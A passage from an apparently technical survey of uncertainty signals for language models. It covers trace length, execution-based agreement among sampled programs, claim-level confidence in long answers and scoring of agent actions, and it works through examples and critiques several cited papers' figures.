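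Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that reasoning training makes trace length informative. They tested six reasoning models built from Qwen2.5 on eight multiple-choice datasets and two sets of short factual questions. The average AUROC of trace length ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 for the reasoning models and from 0.56 to 0.63 for ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The AUROC hardly changed when the prompt did not ask for a confidence level.

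Althoubi disagrees, because length did about equally well on MATH-500 for models with reasoning turned on or built in (0.872 on average) and for the other models (0.878). The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma 3 27B, which Althoubi classes as having no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the conflict to answer format, since solutions to open-ended mathematics problems vary more in length than replies to multiple-choice questions.

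Format probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Devic and colleagues compared models on the same questions and length still predicted correctness better after reasoning training. On TriviaQA, its AUROC rose from 0.608 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.851 for a reasoning model trained from it, though with a different prompt it rose only from 0.759 to 0.815. Both findings make sense if hard mathematics makes almost any model write more, while hard trivia questions mainly make reasoning models write more. Althoubi's claim that the multiple-choice range of 0.521 to 0.798 contains all of Devic's results is also wrong for individual datasets, since one of Devic's models reached 0.829 on MMLU.

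Length could be a signal only of how hard a problem is. To test this, Devic and colleagues ran one reasoning model on 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. Correct solutions got longer as difficulty rose, but length still separated correct from incorrect answers better than chance among problems of similar difficulty. They also tested whether the effect depends on how the reinforcement learning method GRPO penalizes wrong answers, since it penalizes longer ones less per token. Training a 7B model with GRPO raised the average AUROC of length from 0.558 to 0.585, and a version without this bias raised it to 0.591. The bias is therefore not necessary for the effect, though both gains are small.

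Counting words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" gives a similar signal, mostly because longer solutions contain more of them. For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. Anyone proposing a new signal based on a solution's text should check that it does better than a token count.

Combining length with stated confidence can rank answers better than stated confidence alone. Devic and colleagues put the two on the same scale and added them, and the sum ranked answers best in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. But length alone is often a poor guide to whether a single answer is correct. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong solution was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, yet the lengths of right and wrong solutions overlapped substantially.

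A length threshold also has to be chosen to suit the problems. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B averaged 5,251 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME. Sending every solution over 10,000 tokens to a reviewer might pick out the doubtful answers on MATH-500, but on AIME it would probably flag most of the correct answers too.

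## Agreement on program behaviour in code

Software can tell whether two answers to a mathematics problem match by converting both to a standard form, but programs have no such form. Comparing the text of two programs can make agreement seem too low when they look different but do the same thing, or too high when they look almost identical but do different things.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) gives an example in which a text comparison would show more agreement among wrong programs than among correct ones. The task is to count the passengers over 60 in a list of records that store age in the 12th and 13th characters. Three programs from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct use different loops and variable names, but all read the right two characters and are correct. Three programs from a smaller Salesforce model share the same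 loop and differ only in which characters they read. All three are wrong, and they can return three different counts.

Comparing vector representations of code can also miss differences in behaviour. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that find the largest number in a list with programs that find the smallest. Changing one comparison sign turns one kind into the other, so their wording was almost the same. CodeBERT, a model that represents code as vectors, placed both kinds in the same cluster.

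### Grouping programs by what they do

A team can run sampled programs and compare their behaviour instead of their text. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) runs the programs on shared inputs, groups those that behave alike, and then applies its own scores. The procedure has five steps when the score is entropy or agreement.

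1. Sample several programs for the same task. He and colleagues drew ten at temperature 0.6.
2. Generate a set of inputs that every program will receive. These can come from existing tests, from a language model, or from a fuzzer, which makes random changes to valid inputs. No one needs to know the correct outputs.
3. Run each program on each input in isolation, with a time limit. Generated code may delete files or never stop, and a change that one program makes must not affect the next.
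4. Record each output, or the type of error if the program fails. This list is the program's execution signature.
5. Group the programs with identical signatures, and compute the entropy over the groups or the share of samples that match the submitted program.

Suppose a model writes five functions, A to E, that should return the median of a list. A, B and C are correct. D returns the lower of the two middle values for even-length lists, and E crashes on a list with one item.

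| Program | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 2.5 | error |

The groups have 3, 1 and 1 members, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95 nats. Without the input [1, 2, 3, 4], D would have the same signature as the correct programs, so the groups would have 4 and 1 members and the entropy would fall to 0.50 nats. If D were the submitted program, its agreement would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 with no change to its code.

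### What a disagreement proves

If a task has only one correct behaviour, two programs that give different outputs for the same input cannot both be right. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this to derive a lower bound on the error rate. They define incoherence as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. When that happens, at least one of the outputs is wrong. Each output is wrong with probability E, so the probability that at least one of them is wrong cannot exceed 2E. Therefore

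E ≥ incoherence / 2.

In the median example, two programs drawn at random (with replacement) give different outputs on a random input 21.3% of the time. This incoherence means that at least 10.7% of outputs must be wrong, and the actual error rate is 2 of 15, or 13.3%. Incoherence gives no upper bound on the error rate, because it would be zero if all five programs made D's mistake.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python tasks. When they sampled ten programs per task, they found some incoherence in 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made errors. Sampling 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by 8 percentage points.

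The reported guarantee of no false positives applies to tasks, not to submitted programs. A disagreement proves that the model can write a wrong program for the task. In the median example, the check would flag the task even if the system submitted A, which is correct. The disagreement still helps a reviewer because it comes with a specific input. Someone who sees that the programs return 2 and 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] can decide which is right without reading all the code.

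### Searching all possible inputs

Symbolic execution could in principle automatically find an input on which two programs behave differently. It replaces the input with variables and works out the conditions under which each path through a program runs. A solver then uses these conditions to look for an input that gives different results.

Sharma and David applied this method to five programs per problem from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They treated two programs as equivalent if the tool found no difference between them within ten seconds. On the easy problems, with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, their uncertainty score had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests passed. When an entailment model formed the groups, the correlation was −0.04. The probability GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct assigned to the program should correlate positively with the share of tests passed,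 but the correlation was only 0.17.

However, the printed formula adds up the logarithms of the group probabilities without weighting them, so the score is not semantic entropy. For the three Salesforce programs, the paper gives a score of 7.4 from probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The entropy on the same scale would be about 0.002, which indicates almost no uncertainty. Because rare groups strongly affect the score, the results mainly support checking whether programs behave differently at all.

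Sharma and David also used the score to decide when the model should withhold a program. They report 81.2% accuracy, 17.5% false negatives and 0.01% false positives. The three should add up to 100%, which leaves 1.3% for false positives. That is still low, but over a hundred times the printed figure, so the 0.01 is probably a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake.

Symbolic execution did less well in a later comparison. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of grouping programs on LiveCodeBench, and grouping by actual outputs gave the strongest correlation with correctness. The symbolic tool often ran out of time on complex programs, so the default rule treated them as equivalent. It also explored impossible inputs, such as arrays with a negative length, unless someone first specified which inputs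 were valid.

### Measuring the distance between groups

Entropy treats two groups of programs as equally different whether they disagree on one input or all of them. He and colleagues instead define the distance between two groups as the average difference between their outputs across all inputs. Two normal outputs have a difference of 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. The difference is 1 if only one program crashes, 0.8 if both crash with different errors, and 0.6 if both crash with the same error.

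In the two proposed scores, pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j, and c is the group that contains the submitted program.

SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of groups

DSDE = Σ pᵢ d_cᵢ, summed over all groups other than c

In the median example, the correct group is 1/3 away from both D and E, which are 2/3 apart. SDE is 0.107 whichever program the system submits, but DSDE is higher for D (0.333) than for A (0.133), reflecting the greater risk of submitting D. If D and E had differed from A on every input, the entropy would still be 0.95, but A's DSDE would be 0.4.

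The table shows AUROC on LiveCodeBench. The incoherence column is for DiffTrust, Valentin and colleagues' software.

| Model | DSDE | SDE | Incoherence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.669 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.534 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.688 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.606 | 0.687 |

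He et al. attribute SDE's large lead over incoherence to its graded distances, but this explanation is doubtful. Valentin et al.'s definition of incoherence already counts the share of inputs on which programs differ. In the median example, SDE is exactly half the incoherence. The same is true whenever no two programs crash on the same input, so the two measures would then rank tasks identically. The gap probably comes from the inputs, the treatment of crashes, or the implementation of incoherence used in the comparison.

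Some of the numbers also need checking. DSDE has the same AUROC to four decimal places for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, although the first solved 31% of the problems and the second solved 49%.

The choice of inputs matters more to a team than the choice between these two scores. The main experiments started the fuzzer from the benchmark's own test inputs and also used the benchmark's tests to judge which programs were correct. A team with a new task may have no such tests. When He and colleagues generated inputs from only the function's interface and the prompt, DSDE for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. Increasing the number of inputs from 10 to 1,000 produced no measurable gain on a subset of 50 problems, perhaps because most wrong programs already differed from the others on a few typical inputs.

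Ren and colleagues also use degrees of agreement. They link the programs in a network by how similarly they behave, then compute an entropy from the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the network. They tested eight models on code completion, synthesis, repair and translation, and report AUROCs above 0.85 on several benchmarks. Grouping by behaviour can therefore work for repaired and translated code as well as new functions.

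### Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent

Running the code is not always practical. A query may need a private database, or a function may depend on software that cannot be installed in the test environment. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs for the same inputs.

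Five models each wrote one program by greedy decoding and ten more at temperature 1 for each of 1,711 problems. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 2.5. Of the problems, 1,055 were in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether programs were equivalent, and tests or a comparison with a reference query determined whether they were correct.

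The judgments give three scores. The functional equivalence rate is the share of the ten samples that match the greedy program. Functional entropy is the entropy over the groups formed by all eleven programs, and the third score depends on the number of groups. All three performed similarly, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 on Python, 0.62 to 0.70 on Java and 0.66 to 0.84 on SQL.

This table compares functional entropy with other signals, with results averaged over the five models. CodeBLEU measures how much two programs overlap in wording, syntax and data flow. It does not support SQL.

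| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| P(True) | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.719 |
| CodeBLEU similarity to the samples | 0.783 | 0.672 | – |
| Confidence at the least certain token | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Length-normalized sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| Stated confidence | 0.703 | 0.595 | 0.641 |

The models stated their confidence on a six-level scale, and results for stated confidence ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across the 15 combinations of model and language. The score in the fourth row is the highest entropy at any position in the program, calculated over the most probable tokens at that position. It was usually the best token-based score, and it needs only one program. Averaging over a whole program probably hides the few tokens that matter, as it did with the birth year in the earlier Jefferson example.

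Semantic entropy with an ordinary entailment model and the corresponding count of groups both scored close to chance, from 0.47 to 0.58, except for one result of 0.74 on Python. The entailment model put all eleven programs in a single group for over 80% of the Python and SQL problems, so those problems could not be ranked against each other. A score based on the model's raw probability that two programs do not contradict each other did better, reaching 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. Part of the failure therefore comes from reducing a weak model's probabilities to yes-or-no decisions.

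The scores based on functional equivalence had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations. These are the four exceptions:

| Language and model | Best signal | Best equivalence-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Java, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CodeBLEU, 0.690 | 0.628 |
| Java, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Lowest token probability, 0.705 | 0.701 |
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | P(True), 0.749 | 0.745 |
| SQL, GPT-4o | P(True), 0.818 | 0.778 |

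Two of these gaps are only 0.004, which is too small to matter with a few hundred problems. The same caution applies to some of the 11 wins, especially since the equivalence family had three chances to win each comparison, one for each of its scores.

The Java results are the weakest. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid structure makes the samples less varied. The tasks themselves may also be flawed. All five models solved between 48% and 57% of the Java problems, which are translations of basic Python exercises, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the harder Python contest problems. If many failures came from requirements that were tested but missing from the task description, every sample could contain the same error, and measuring agreement would not detect it.

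The highest SQL result, 0.842, came from GPT-4o-mini, which answered only 21% of the questions correctly. As with MedicalQA, using a more accurate model would help more than ranking this one's answers well.

### How far to trust the judge

Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge by running some of the programs. In 93% to 97% of the groups with more than one member, all the programs produced the same result. For Python this meant identical outputs, but for SQL it only meant that the queries all passed or all failed. The SQL check is weaker because two wrong queries can fail for different reasons and still count as agreeing.

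The judge more often separated programs that behaved the same. It put 10% to 18% of the Python programs, and 42% to 45% of the correct SQL queries, in a different group from most of the programs with the same outputs. These figures are upper limits on the error rate, since programs that match on the tests may behave differently on other inputs. Such mistakes make the model look less certain than it is, and would harm the ranking most if they mainly affected correct programs.

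The judge's instructions also conflict, because programs with "Minor variations in edge case handling" count as equivalent but programs with different outputs do not. A judge that followed the first rule could group E, which fails only on a one-item list, with the correct median functions. A team whose users depend on edge cases should remove that rule and measure again.

Judging added little to the total cost when the model writing the code was expensive. For GPT-4o on SQL, the ten extra samples cost $0.41 per problem and the judging at most $0.02. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Python, the samples cost $0.005 and the judging between $0.01 and $0.05.

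No study has compared judging programs with running them on the same set of programs, but two results come from similar enough setups to be informative. For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, functional entropy, which uses a judge, scored 0.859. DSDE, which runs the programs, scored 0.844, or 0.787 without the benchmark's inputs. The temperatures and number of samples differed slightly, so the gap between 0.859 and 0.844 may mean little. Still, a judge that reads the whole program may notice a difference that running it on ten inputs would not reveal.

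He and colleagues' semantic entropy baseline also uses a language model to form the groups, but it scored much lower, at 0.607, for the same model and benchmark. They classify it as natural-language entailment, so its judge was probably comparing meanings instead of outputs. Claims that language-model judging works or fails are hard to interpret without the judge's prompt.

All five models in Bouchard and colleagues' study are closed and came out before 2026, so the results may not hold for newer or open-weight models. Three of the four authors work for CVS Health, which publishes the software library containing these methods, and the fourth did at the time of the study. Readers can check the main claims against the detailed results, but an independent test on current models would be better evidence.

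### Mixing programs from two models

Agreement on program behaviour, like agreement on short answers, cannot reveal a mistake that a model repeats in every sample. Wei and colleagues sampled six programs per problem from two small models and looked at easy LiveCodeBench problems on which at least three of the six were wrong. At least five programs shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and on 49% for Qwen3-8B. The figure fell to 6% when three of the six programs came from each model, in which case five programs can share a wrong behaviour only if both models make the same mistake.

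The method gives each model equal weight and computes the entropy over the combined groups. This entropy equals the average of the models' own entropies plus a term for the disagreement between them. If one model writes three programs that share one wrong behaviour and the other writes three that share a different one, each model has an entropy of 0, but the combined entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The gains from combining samples from different models are unclear. Replacing half of Qwen3-8B's 12 samples with samples from GLM4-9B strengthened the correlation between entropy and correctness from −0.674 to −0.740, but GLM4-9B alone reached −0.737. The evidence is better for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had correlations of −0.596 and −0.668 separately and −0.712 together. Adding samples from a smaller model in the same family made no difference for gpt-oss-120B.

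Wei and colleagues also measured the share of correct programs a system could accept while accepting only 5% of the wrong ones. Mixing models raised this share from 40% to 72% for Qwen3-8B, from 18% to 49% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 41% to 60% for gpt-oss-20B. The system always submitted a program from the largest group, so mixing changed the submitted programs as well as the score.

Ties probably affect these figures too. For Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B without mixing, the share at 5% is almost exactly half the share at 10%, as it would be if both lay on a straight line from zero. So more than 10% of the wrong programs probably had complete agreement, in which case no threshold could reach the 5% target.

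### When matching behaviour is misleading

The choice of test inputs can create false disagreement as well as hide real errors. For example, the median of an empty list is undefined, so one correct function might return nothing and another might raise an error. Testing them on an empty list would put them in different groups. The inputs should be valid for the task and include edge cases, such as lists with one item, an even number of items or repeated values.

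Crashes can create false agreement. If the test environment lacks a library that all five programs import, every run ends in the same error, every signature matches, and the entropy is 0. A program that fails on every input should go to review however closely it agrees with the others, and many such failures at once suggest a fault in the environment.

Time limits have a similar problem. The 0.2 seconds per input that He and colleagues allowed could cause a slow but correct program to be counted as an error. Small inputs have the opposite effect, because a program that would take hours on real data can produce the same output as an efficient one on a list of three numbers. Ren and colleagues list such efficiency gaps among the failures of their method. If speed is part of the task, at least one input should be large, with a time limit suited to its size.

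Grouping programs by their output assumes that correct programs behave the same way, which is false for tasks with several valid behaviours. Correct programs may return the same items in a different order, round differently or use random numbers. Sorting outputs when order does not matter, rounding them and fixing the random seed removes many of these differences. For BigCodeBench, whose tasks often allow a range of outputs, He and colleagues grouped programs by which requirements they met instead of by exact output. Even so, AUROC was only 0.668, compared with 0.844 for the same model on LiveCodeBench.

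A shared misreading of the task is harder to detect. If a model takes "median" to mean the lower middle value, all its programs may agree on every input, so testing more inputs will not reveal the error. Tests written by the same model could add false confidence, since their expected outputs may contain the same mistake. A second model may read the task differently, but the more direct check is for a person to work out the correct output for a few inputs from the task description before seeing what the programs return.

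## Long answers, open-ended writing and agent tasks

Evaluators can usually mark a short answer or a program right or wrong using an answer key or a set of tests, but a long answer can be partly right. For example, a biography may give the correct birthplace but the wrong date of death. AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, so evaluators must either score the quality of the whole output or split it into claims and label each one true or false.

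Counting a long answer as wrong if it contains any error is rarely useful. If an answer makes 25 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being true, it has only a 78% chance of containing no errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were true. At that rate, almost every biography would count as wrong, leaving too few correct ones to measure how well confidence separates the two groups.

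Labelling claims ignores omissions. Every claim in an answer about a drug may be true even though the answer leaves out a dangerous interaction.

### Scoring one claim at a time

The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the answer into claims. A language model usually does this, and each claim should make sense on its own, so "He died in 1824" becomes "Thomas Jefferson died in 1824".
2. Score each claim. To measure agreement, sample several new answers to the original prompt and use an entailment model to estimate how likely it is that each one supports the claim. The score is the average of these probabilities. To get a stated confidence, ask the model how likely the claim is to be true. To get a token-based score, multiply the probabilities of the tokens that express the claim.
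3. Label some of the claims against a reference and compute AUROC over them. This step is only for choosing a signal.
4. Flag the low-scoring claims, or combine all the scores into one for the whole answer.

Suppose a model writes that Thomas Jefferson was born in 1743, studied at the College of William & Mary, and died in 1824. The first two claims are true, but Jefferson died in 1826. The table shows how five new biographies might treat each claim and how confident the model might say it is in each.

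| Claim | Support | Don't mention | Contradict | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1743 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 99% |
| Studied at William & Mary | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 90% |
| Died in 1824 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 95% |

The false claim has the lowest agreement, so the AUROC for agreement is 1. Its stated confidence falls between those of the two true claims, so the AUROC for stated confidence is 0.5. The average agreement for the whole biography is 0.53. Deleting claims with agreement below 0.3 would remove only the false one, but a cut-off of 0.5 would also remove the true claim about the college.

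The college claim scores low because three of the new biographies leave it out. In their LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues concluded that sampling methods cannot work on claims because new texts may, like these, diverge too much from the original. Bouchard and colleagues compared counting support with counting only contradictions, which would avoid this problem and give the college claim a perfect score. Counting support ranked claims better in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the AUROC was 0.79 when counting support and 0.72 when counting only contradictions. A claim therefore seems more likely to be false if the model's other answers leave it out, even when none of them contradicts it.

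### How the signals compare on claims

Bouchard and colleagues used 500 prompts for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models from the Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4 families each wrote one answer and ten more samples per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked each one against the relevant Wikipedia article. The AUROCs below are averages over the five models.

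| Claim score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the new answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Best graph-based score | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Best question-based score | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Support in the new answers beat stated confidence for every model on both datasets. The advantage was less reliable for whole sentences. On sentences from GPT-4o's science and geography answers, for example, stated confidence scored 0.64 and support scored 0.63. A sentence can mix true and false claims, which makes it harder to score and label.

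The graph-based scores link each claim in the samples to the answers that support it, and give higher confidence to claims that are more central in the graph. With ten samples, this takes about 31 extra model calls per answer, compared with 11 for the simpler score, and the table shows no benefit.

The question-based scores adapt a method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed for long answers. It turns each claim into a question, asks the model it several times, and compares the replies. Single claims often make poor questions. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" could become "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian and a writer, so correct replies may differ. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with larger units that combined several facts. The method also requires about 175 extra model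 calls for an answer with 25 claims.

The two judges usually agreed on the labels, with GPT-4o giving the same label as Gemini to 89% to 92% of a balanced sample of claims. However, both may mark a true but obscure detail as unsupported if the Wikipedia article omits it. The model's other answers may omit the same detail, so this mistake could make agreement among answers look like a better confidence signal than it is.

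The study tested sequence probability only on whole answers, so it doesn't show where token probability would rank. The LM-Polygraph benchmark applies token-based scores and P(True) to claims, but not agreement or ordinary stated confidence. Neither study therefore compares all three signals on the same claims.

Some evidence suggests that token probability is worth including in such a comparison. Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, tested scores on nine datasets of short claims, and sequence probability was the strongest existing baseline. Only some of the claims came from long model answers. Others were written by people or generated from rules, so some scores were for text the model might never have produced.

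They also had language models write new scoring programs, keep the better ones and revise them over hundreds of rounds. The best program improved AUROC by up to 6.7% relative to the baselines. Several programs gave more weight to later tokens, perhaps because the subject of a claim often comes first and the detail that could be wrong comes last, as in "Jefferson died in 1824".

Claim-conditioned probability, a method included in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, deals with the same problem more directly. It replaces individual tokens with the model's other likely choices and checks how much the meaning changes. Replacing "died" with "passed", as in "passed away", leaves the claim intact, but replacing 1824 with 1826 does not. The score can then reflect doubt about the year but not about the wording.

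### From claims back to the whole answer

A team that reviews whole answers needs one score per answer. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores and measured the average's correlation with the share of true claims. For biographies, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.73 when claims were scored by their support in the new answers. Length-normalized sequence probability had correlations of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. The Gemini models reason before they answer, which may make the token probabilities of the answer reflect less uncertainty.

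Using the lowest claim score instead of the average reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, probably because one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the other 24. The lowest score may still suit a team that cannot accept even one false claim, since the share of true claims is then the wrong thing to predict.

Another option is to delete the doubtful claims and have a model rewrite the answer from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, that deletes 23 of the 28 false ones but also 27 of the 72 true ones, which is more than a third of the correct information. A person who checked the 50 low-scoring claims would find the same 23 errors and could keep the 27 true claims.

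The rewritten text also doesn't show readers where the model was uncertain. To limit this risk, the study's software returns the original answer and each claim's score along with the shortened version.

### Summaries and translations

A summary or translation has no natural boundary between right and wrong, so evaluators usually give it a quality score. The LM-Polygraph benchmark therefore used PRR, which doesn't require a cutoff score for correctness.

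Seleznyov and colleagues report PRR for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of dialogue summaries and four sets of translations. They calculated it from only the first half of the rejection curve, because a team would rarely reject more than half of its outputs.

| Score | Summaries | Translations (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.327 | 0.366 |
| Perplexity | 0.324 | 0.384 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.326 | 0.386 |

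The choice of score made almost no difference for summaries. The two length-normalized scores did slightly better on translations. In the earlier study of length correction, longer translations were not worse than shorter ones. All these values are well below the 0.90 that sequence probability reached on grade-school mathematics in the same tests.

Part of that difference probably arises because the study measured quality by word overlap. The study also didn't compare stated confidence or agreement, so a team with many summaries to review should test those itself, preferably against human quality ratings.

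### False claims that follow from earlier ones

Claims in a long answer depend on one another, because the model writes each one with all the earlier text as input. If it has already written that a scientist moved to Berlin, it may then invent a laboratory there. Researchers call this snowballing.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long answers from several Qwen3 models. Claude labelled each claim after searching the web for evidence. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported claim, a ratio of 1.71. For the smallest model, the ratio was only 1.08. The effect also appeared within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so differences in difficulty between topics cannot explain all of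 it. But neighbouring claims may still share a difficult subtopic, such as an obscure period in someone's life.

The study then tested whether semantic entropy can detect the later errors. It compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims that directly followed it.

| Qwen3 model | First unsupported claim | Claims that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
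| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the claims that followed a first error than for the first error itself, and these later claims were nearly four times as common. A reviewer who checked the highest-entropy claims would therefore tend to find the first error in a run and miss the later ones.

The table contains no supported claims, so it cannot show that semantic entropy goes "blind" on these unsupported claims, as Chakrabarti describes it. Once an answer has a subject and a direction, any continuation may become easier to predict, so entropy could fall for true claims too. If it fell by the same amount, the later errors would still have higher entropy than the true claims around them. An AUROC for claims at the same point in an answer would show whether they do, but Chakrabarti explicitly does not claim to compare detectors.

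How a team draws its samples may also matter. If it samples new continuations of the existing text, they all start from the same false claim. Entirely new answers don't have that claim in their prompts, so they should be less likely to repeat the claims that followed from it. Either way, a reviewer who finds a false claim should also check the next few, whatever their scores.

### Questioning a claim from both sides

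*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines token probability with a consistency check to decide whether the model can judge a claim from memory or should search for evidence.

The first part of the score, certainty, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to tokens that mean "true" and the total it gives to tokens that mean "false" when it judges the claim. The second part is consistency. The model writes several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. An entailment model estimates how often the two sets contradict each other on average, and consistency is 1 minus that value.

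For example, a model that has learned Australia's capital should reject "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and name Canberra under either assumption. The explanations then agree, so consistency is high. If both scores are high, the system accepts the model's verdict. If both are low, it runs a long search, and if only one is low, it runs a shorter search aimed at the likely problem.

Both parts of the score have weaknesses. Certainty is 1 whenever the two most probable tokens give the same verdict. If "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.21, the totals are nearly tied at 0.55 and 0.45, but certainty is still 1. Consistency can also be high when both sets of explanations are too vague to contradict each other, or when the model repeats the same misconception in both.

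The combined score was better calibrated than stated confidence on three fact-checking datasets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, it reduced calibration error from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points. The full system also outperformed earlier fact-checkers in most comparisons. With GPT-4o on claims that require several facts, its F1 score for false claims was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for one earlier system. This F1 score combines the share of false claims the system found with the share of its "false" verdicts that were right. Neither result measures ranking, and the F1 score also depends on how well the system searches. A team could use this check on the claims in a long answer, but it should first compute the AUROC of the combined score and of each of its components.

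### Essays and advice

People don't agree on what counts as an error in an essay or a piece of advice. Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims from their claim-level tests because nobody can definitively verify them. That is reasonable for a biography, but it would remove most of the content of a career recommendation or a book review.

Agreement between samples is also harder to interpret for open-ended writing. Two essays can defend opposite positions equally well, and five samples that all recommend the same job may only show that the model tends to recommend that job. A team can still check the factual claims in the text. To rank the writing itself, it could ask several people to score a sample of outputs for a specific purpose and use those scores to compute PRR. PRR would then measure how well a confidence signal predicts those people's judgments, but it would mean little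 if they disagreed strongly.

### Agents that take many actions

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Success can depend on dozens of actions. If a task takes 20 actions, and the agent has an independent 97% chance of getting each one right and can't undo mistakes, it succeeds only 54% of the time.

How a team combines the scores for an agent's actions should depend on how mistakes affect the task. For example, one run might have 19 actions with a confidence of 0.99 and one with 0.50, while another has 20 actions at 0.966. The averages are almost the same, and if we treat the scores as probabilities and multiply them, we get 0.41 for the first run and 0.50 for the second. The lowest scores are much further apart, at 0.50 and 0.966. The team should use the lowest score if the doubtful action is deleting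 a file, but that score exaggerates the danger if the action is opening a cupboard, because the agent can try another one if the first is wrong.

Agreement is difficult to measure over whole runs because two successful agents may take different actions, so it makes more sense to compare the final states than the lists of actions. Each extra sample is another complete run, and it needs a safe copy of the environment if the actions send emails or spend money. Sampling just the next action takes less compute, but every sample starts from the same history, including any mistakes in it.

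*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) measured how well several signals identify bad actions. Its agent used Qwen3-80B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. At each step, the model wrote its reasoning and then chose one command from a list. GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 steps from 100 runs and marked 856 as bad, judging mostly by whether they repeated earlier actions or did nothing to advance the task.

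| Score | AUROC on the action | AUROC on the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.665 | – |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.545 | – |

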